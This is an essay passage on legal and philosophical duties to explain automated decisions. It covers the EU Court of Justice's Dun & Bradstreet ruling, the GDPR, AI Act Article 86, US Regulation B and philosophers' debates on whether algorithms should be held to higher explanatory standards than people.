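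The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent CK indicated very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

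The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the personal data the company had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted as the same. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The expert was asking for an explanation at the algorithmic level, which would in principle have let CK recalculate the score.

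The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The Court reasoned that people need the explanation to exercise their GDPR rights to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it. Even a complete and correct formula could leave CK with no idea what to object to.

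The program's complexity doesn't excuse the company from giving an explanation either. The explanation must let CK understand which personal data the company used in the decision. The Court added that the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK.

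The Court noted that the Czech and Polish versions of the GDPR use words for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and it read the term as covering both. The term therefore includes more than the logical level, which leaves out procedure. The company has to give a short account that a layperson can follow, much like the reasons a person would give, but it has to be accurate about the steps the program took.

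An explanation can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. In the earlier example, the applicant's missing income and previous default were each enough for a refusal. The lender could truthfully report that changing either fact alone would have made no difference, and still not say which one its program had acted on. The words "actually applied" suggest that the applicant may ask which fact the program used. The judgment doesn't settle whether a report about changed data would be enough in such a case.

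### Other legal duties to explain

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

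The AI Act originally set this right to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules but depends on them to determine which systems count as high-risk. People will therefore probably be able to make little practical use of the right before December 2027.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Lenders can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the regulation requires them to disclose the factors they actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan, as with the age of a car. But lenders don't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so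 "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that lenders who use complex algorithms have the same duty. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, not from that statement, and remains in force.

Even "the factors actually considered" leaves lenders some choice. The commentary lets them select the main reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose someone scored 5 points less for income and 10 points less for repayment history than the average person who just passed. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls might be 20 and 15 points. The main reason would be repayment history on the first comparison and income on the second, and both would be accurate for the same score.

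| Legal rule | When it applies | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation's decision based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B | A refusal of credit | The specific main reasons |

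None of these rules entitles a person to a network's weights. The American rule applies equally to a program and to a loan officer who decides without one. The two European rights exist only where a machine is involved, and some philosophers think such a double standard is unfair.

### Whether machines should explain more than people do

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics of opaque programs overestimate how transparent people are. Much human judgement depends on intuitions and hunches that people can't describe, and people often invent reasons afterwards without noticing. We still hold them to account by the reasons they give. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Nobody demands scans of the councillors' brains, and Zerilli argues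 that scans would be less useful than the two or three considerations that persuaded most members. Zerilli thinks a program that takes over a task from people should normally have to meet only the standard of explanation that applied to them.

Zerilli requires such an explanation to resemble one by beliefs and goals, which keeps it short and understandable. It should also let people predict the program's other outputs much better than chance. For example, a parole program might class prisoners as high-risk if they are over 21 and committed very serious offences, or if they have many previous offences or behaved badly. Someone who knows these rules can predict that it will class a well-behaved 18-year-old with one moderately serious offence as low-risk, and can also object to the rules. If a program associates Hispanic heritage with crime, knowing this is enough to challenge its decision in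 court, whatever the weights are.

Requiring an explanation to predict a system's results rules out pure invention, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Zerilli mentions a real risk assessment tool that used 137 variables, although others could predict its results from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions. Their success doesn't show that the tool based its results on those two variables. Zerilli accepts that an explanation can predict well without being faithful, since this is also true of human explanations.

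People may be stricter with machines than with each other partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues conclude from experiments reported in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, that it may be harmful to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people. The magazine rightly stresses the word "accurate", because the argument applies only to programs that have been shown to decide better than people.

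*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One argument for this view is that Dennett's intentional stance fails when a system has a fault. We have long experience of how people go wrong, for instance when they are tired or prejudiced, but a network can make mistakes that no person would, such as classifying an apple as a phone because of a paper label.

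Scale is another reason for stricter standards. A hidden flaw in a program can affect every court that uses it, while a judge's hidden habit affects only that judge's cases. Inspecting a program, unlike scanning a brain, also doesn't invade anyone's privacy. But these are better reasons to give more information to auditors than to applicants. A list of internal activations would help a refused applicant no more than brain scans would help the council's voters.

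### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people are often wrong about the reasons for their decisions, but argues that giving a reason affects what they do next. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and cites a lack of work experience. If the recruiter then hires someone with no experience, colleagues will criticize the inconsistency. Most people want to avoid such criticism, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. Over time, a reason that was inaccurate when given can come to describe how they make decisions.

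Peters supports this with experiments that others cite as evidence that people don't know their own minds. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs. Most participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But when they chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a study of political opinions, many participants accepted false feedback about their own views. The resulting change in their views could last at least a week, especially in those who had given reasons for the new view.

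Explanations from a separate program such as LIME don't affect the system they describe. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending partly from ethnicity, while the explanation program outputs age as the reason because age is correlated with ethnicity in the data. The explanation will often predict the output correctly, but it will remain wrong until a programmer corrects it. A judge who cited age, by contrast, would be under pressure to decide future cases by age. Peters also warns that people may trust a machine's reasons because they assume that the machine, like a person, will stick to them.

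This is a real difference, but it helps later applicants more than the one who has just received a false reason. Peters acknowledges that a commitment can't change the cause of a past decision. The contrast is also weaker for language models, because the same model writes out the reasoning and gives the answer, and the reasoning can influence the answer. Still, nothing obliges the model to apply the same reason to the next applicant.

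An organisation can take on this obligation for its program. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog recommends that public agencies continue to apply the existing standard for human decisions when they use AI. The agency then remains fully responsible, and people can question it about a decision in ordinary language. If a bank had to answer for its reasons in the same way, it could check whether its program treats other applicants consistently with those reasons, and correct the program if it doesn't.

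### Justification without explanation

Some philosophers think that people affected by a decision mainly need a justification for it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish the reason that moves someone to act from a reason that counts in favour of the action. They imagine a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. His wish to find out explains why he gives blood but doesn't justify it, since he could ask his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

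Babic and colleagues argue that trust doesn't require understanding. Doctors don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but they trust it because of decades of use and the institutions that test medicines. Understanding can also destroy trust. If a simple, transparent program for allocating kidneys reduced the chance of receiving one for anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood the program would rightly stop trusting it.

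They model justification on American appeal courts. An appeal judge normally examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what motivated the trial judge. Similarly, a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why that position is fair, given medical need, the likely benefit of a transplant, a ban on considering race and similar considerations. A list of influential features from LIME wouldn't explain why the position is fair.

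But their examples also show that a justification can depend on an explanation. They imagine a queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health come before 50 younger Black patients in good health. They suggest that this seemingly indefensible order might be justifiable if it came from coin flips. Chance would almost never produce such a queue, but finding out whether it did requires knowing how the program works. In another example, a rule to treat the sickest patients first leads to more refusals for Black patients. They say that this may be acceptable if white patients really are sicker, but may not be if the program fails to recognise illness in Black patients. They also grant that evidence that the trial judge took a bribe would matter even in the appeal court.

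A justification is therefore enough only if the facts it assumes about the program are true. Auditors can sometimes establish these facts from outcomes and tests, without looking inside the program. For example, they could discover the penalty for red sports cars by changing only the car in a patient's record. In other cases they may need to know the program's steps.

Babic and colleagues also doubt that methods like LIME explain anything, because a simple model that fits one case can be wrong about others. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) replies that scientists often gain understanding from models that misrepresent their subject. A physics textbook that ignores friction can still explain why a ball speeds up as it rolls downhill. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) points out that some uncertainty is unavoidable even in science done entirely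 by people, and argues that explainable AI can give public reasons for accepting the outputs of opaque systems.

A simplified explanation is acceptable if it leaves out only what doesn't matter to the person asking. Someone who wants to contest a decision may not need to know about a hundred minor factors. But if the program used ethnicity and the explanation cites age instead, it hides the person's best ground for a complaint, so it isn't good enough however well it predicts the program's outputs.

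### What users, affected persons and auditors can ask for

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik matched explanations to people's roles. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) makes a similar idea more precise by defining a system as transparent to a person if the system's structure can settle the questions that the person's role entitles them to ask. The paper applies this definition to a recruitment program that a Swedish municipality was considering. A candidate may ask why the municipality rejected them, a recruiter how the program produced a score, and an auditor whether all candidates are treated equally. The candidate's question is partly about the other applicants and the people who made the final choice, so an account of the algorithm alone can't answer it. If the system doesn't contain the information that a question requires, an explanation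 method can at best approximate the answer.

The philosophical arguments support different duties towards these groups:

| Argument | Users | Affected persons | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons are enough, as for people (Zerilli) | Reasons that help them predict the program | Short reasons that they can dispute | Tests of whether the reasons predict new outputs |
| Machines should meet a higher standard (Günther and Kasirzadeh) | Warnings about errors that no person would make | Reasons that someone has checked against the program | Access to the program's steps and, where necessary, its parts |
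| Human reasons bind those who give them (Peters) | Notice that the program isn't bound by its stated reasons | An organisation that answers for the reasons | Records of whether later decisions follow the stated reasons |
| Justification is enough (Babic and colleagues) | Evidence that the program is reliable | Moral grounds for the decision | The pattern of outcomes, and how it arose if this affects the justification |

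These duties follow fairly naturally from the papers' arguments, though the papers don't state all of them. They are mostly compatible, because an applicant can receive a short reason while an auditor checks it against the program. The conflict is over whether anyone has to do this check. If Zerilli is right, it is usually enough that the stated reasons predict the program's outputs as well as human reasons predict human decisions. The European and American rules are stricter because they require the stated reasons to be the ones actually applied or considered.

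The stricter rule is better for credit refusals, because a false reason can lead an applicant to correct the wrong thing and can hide unlawful discrimination from the person best placed to complain about it. The expense of following the rule would be hard to justify for a program that recommends films.

A right to an explanation is of little use to people who cannot contest the decision. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) asked 14 experts about explaining and contesting public decisions, taking as their example a French program that flags welfare recipients for possible fraud. The experts thought that each was important for the other to be effective, and that neither would work if the policy behind a system conflicted with the values of trustworthy AI. A recipient may get a faithful account of why the program flagged them and still have good reason to object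 to the whole scheme.

Companies often resist detailed checks by claiming trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a company which makes this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. The Court also held that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The authority or court can therefore check a short explanation against the full procedure without making the procedure public. CK needed such a check because Dun & Bradstreet's disclosed score indicated good credit, and its explanation did not account for the refusal.
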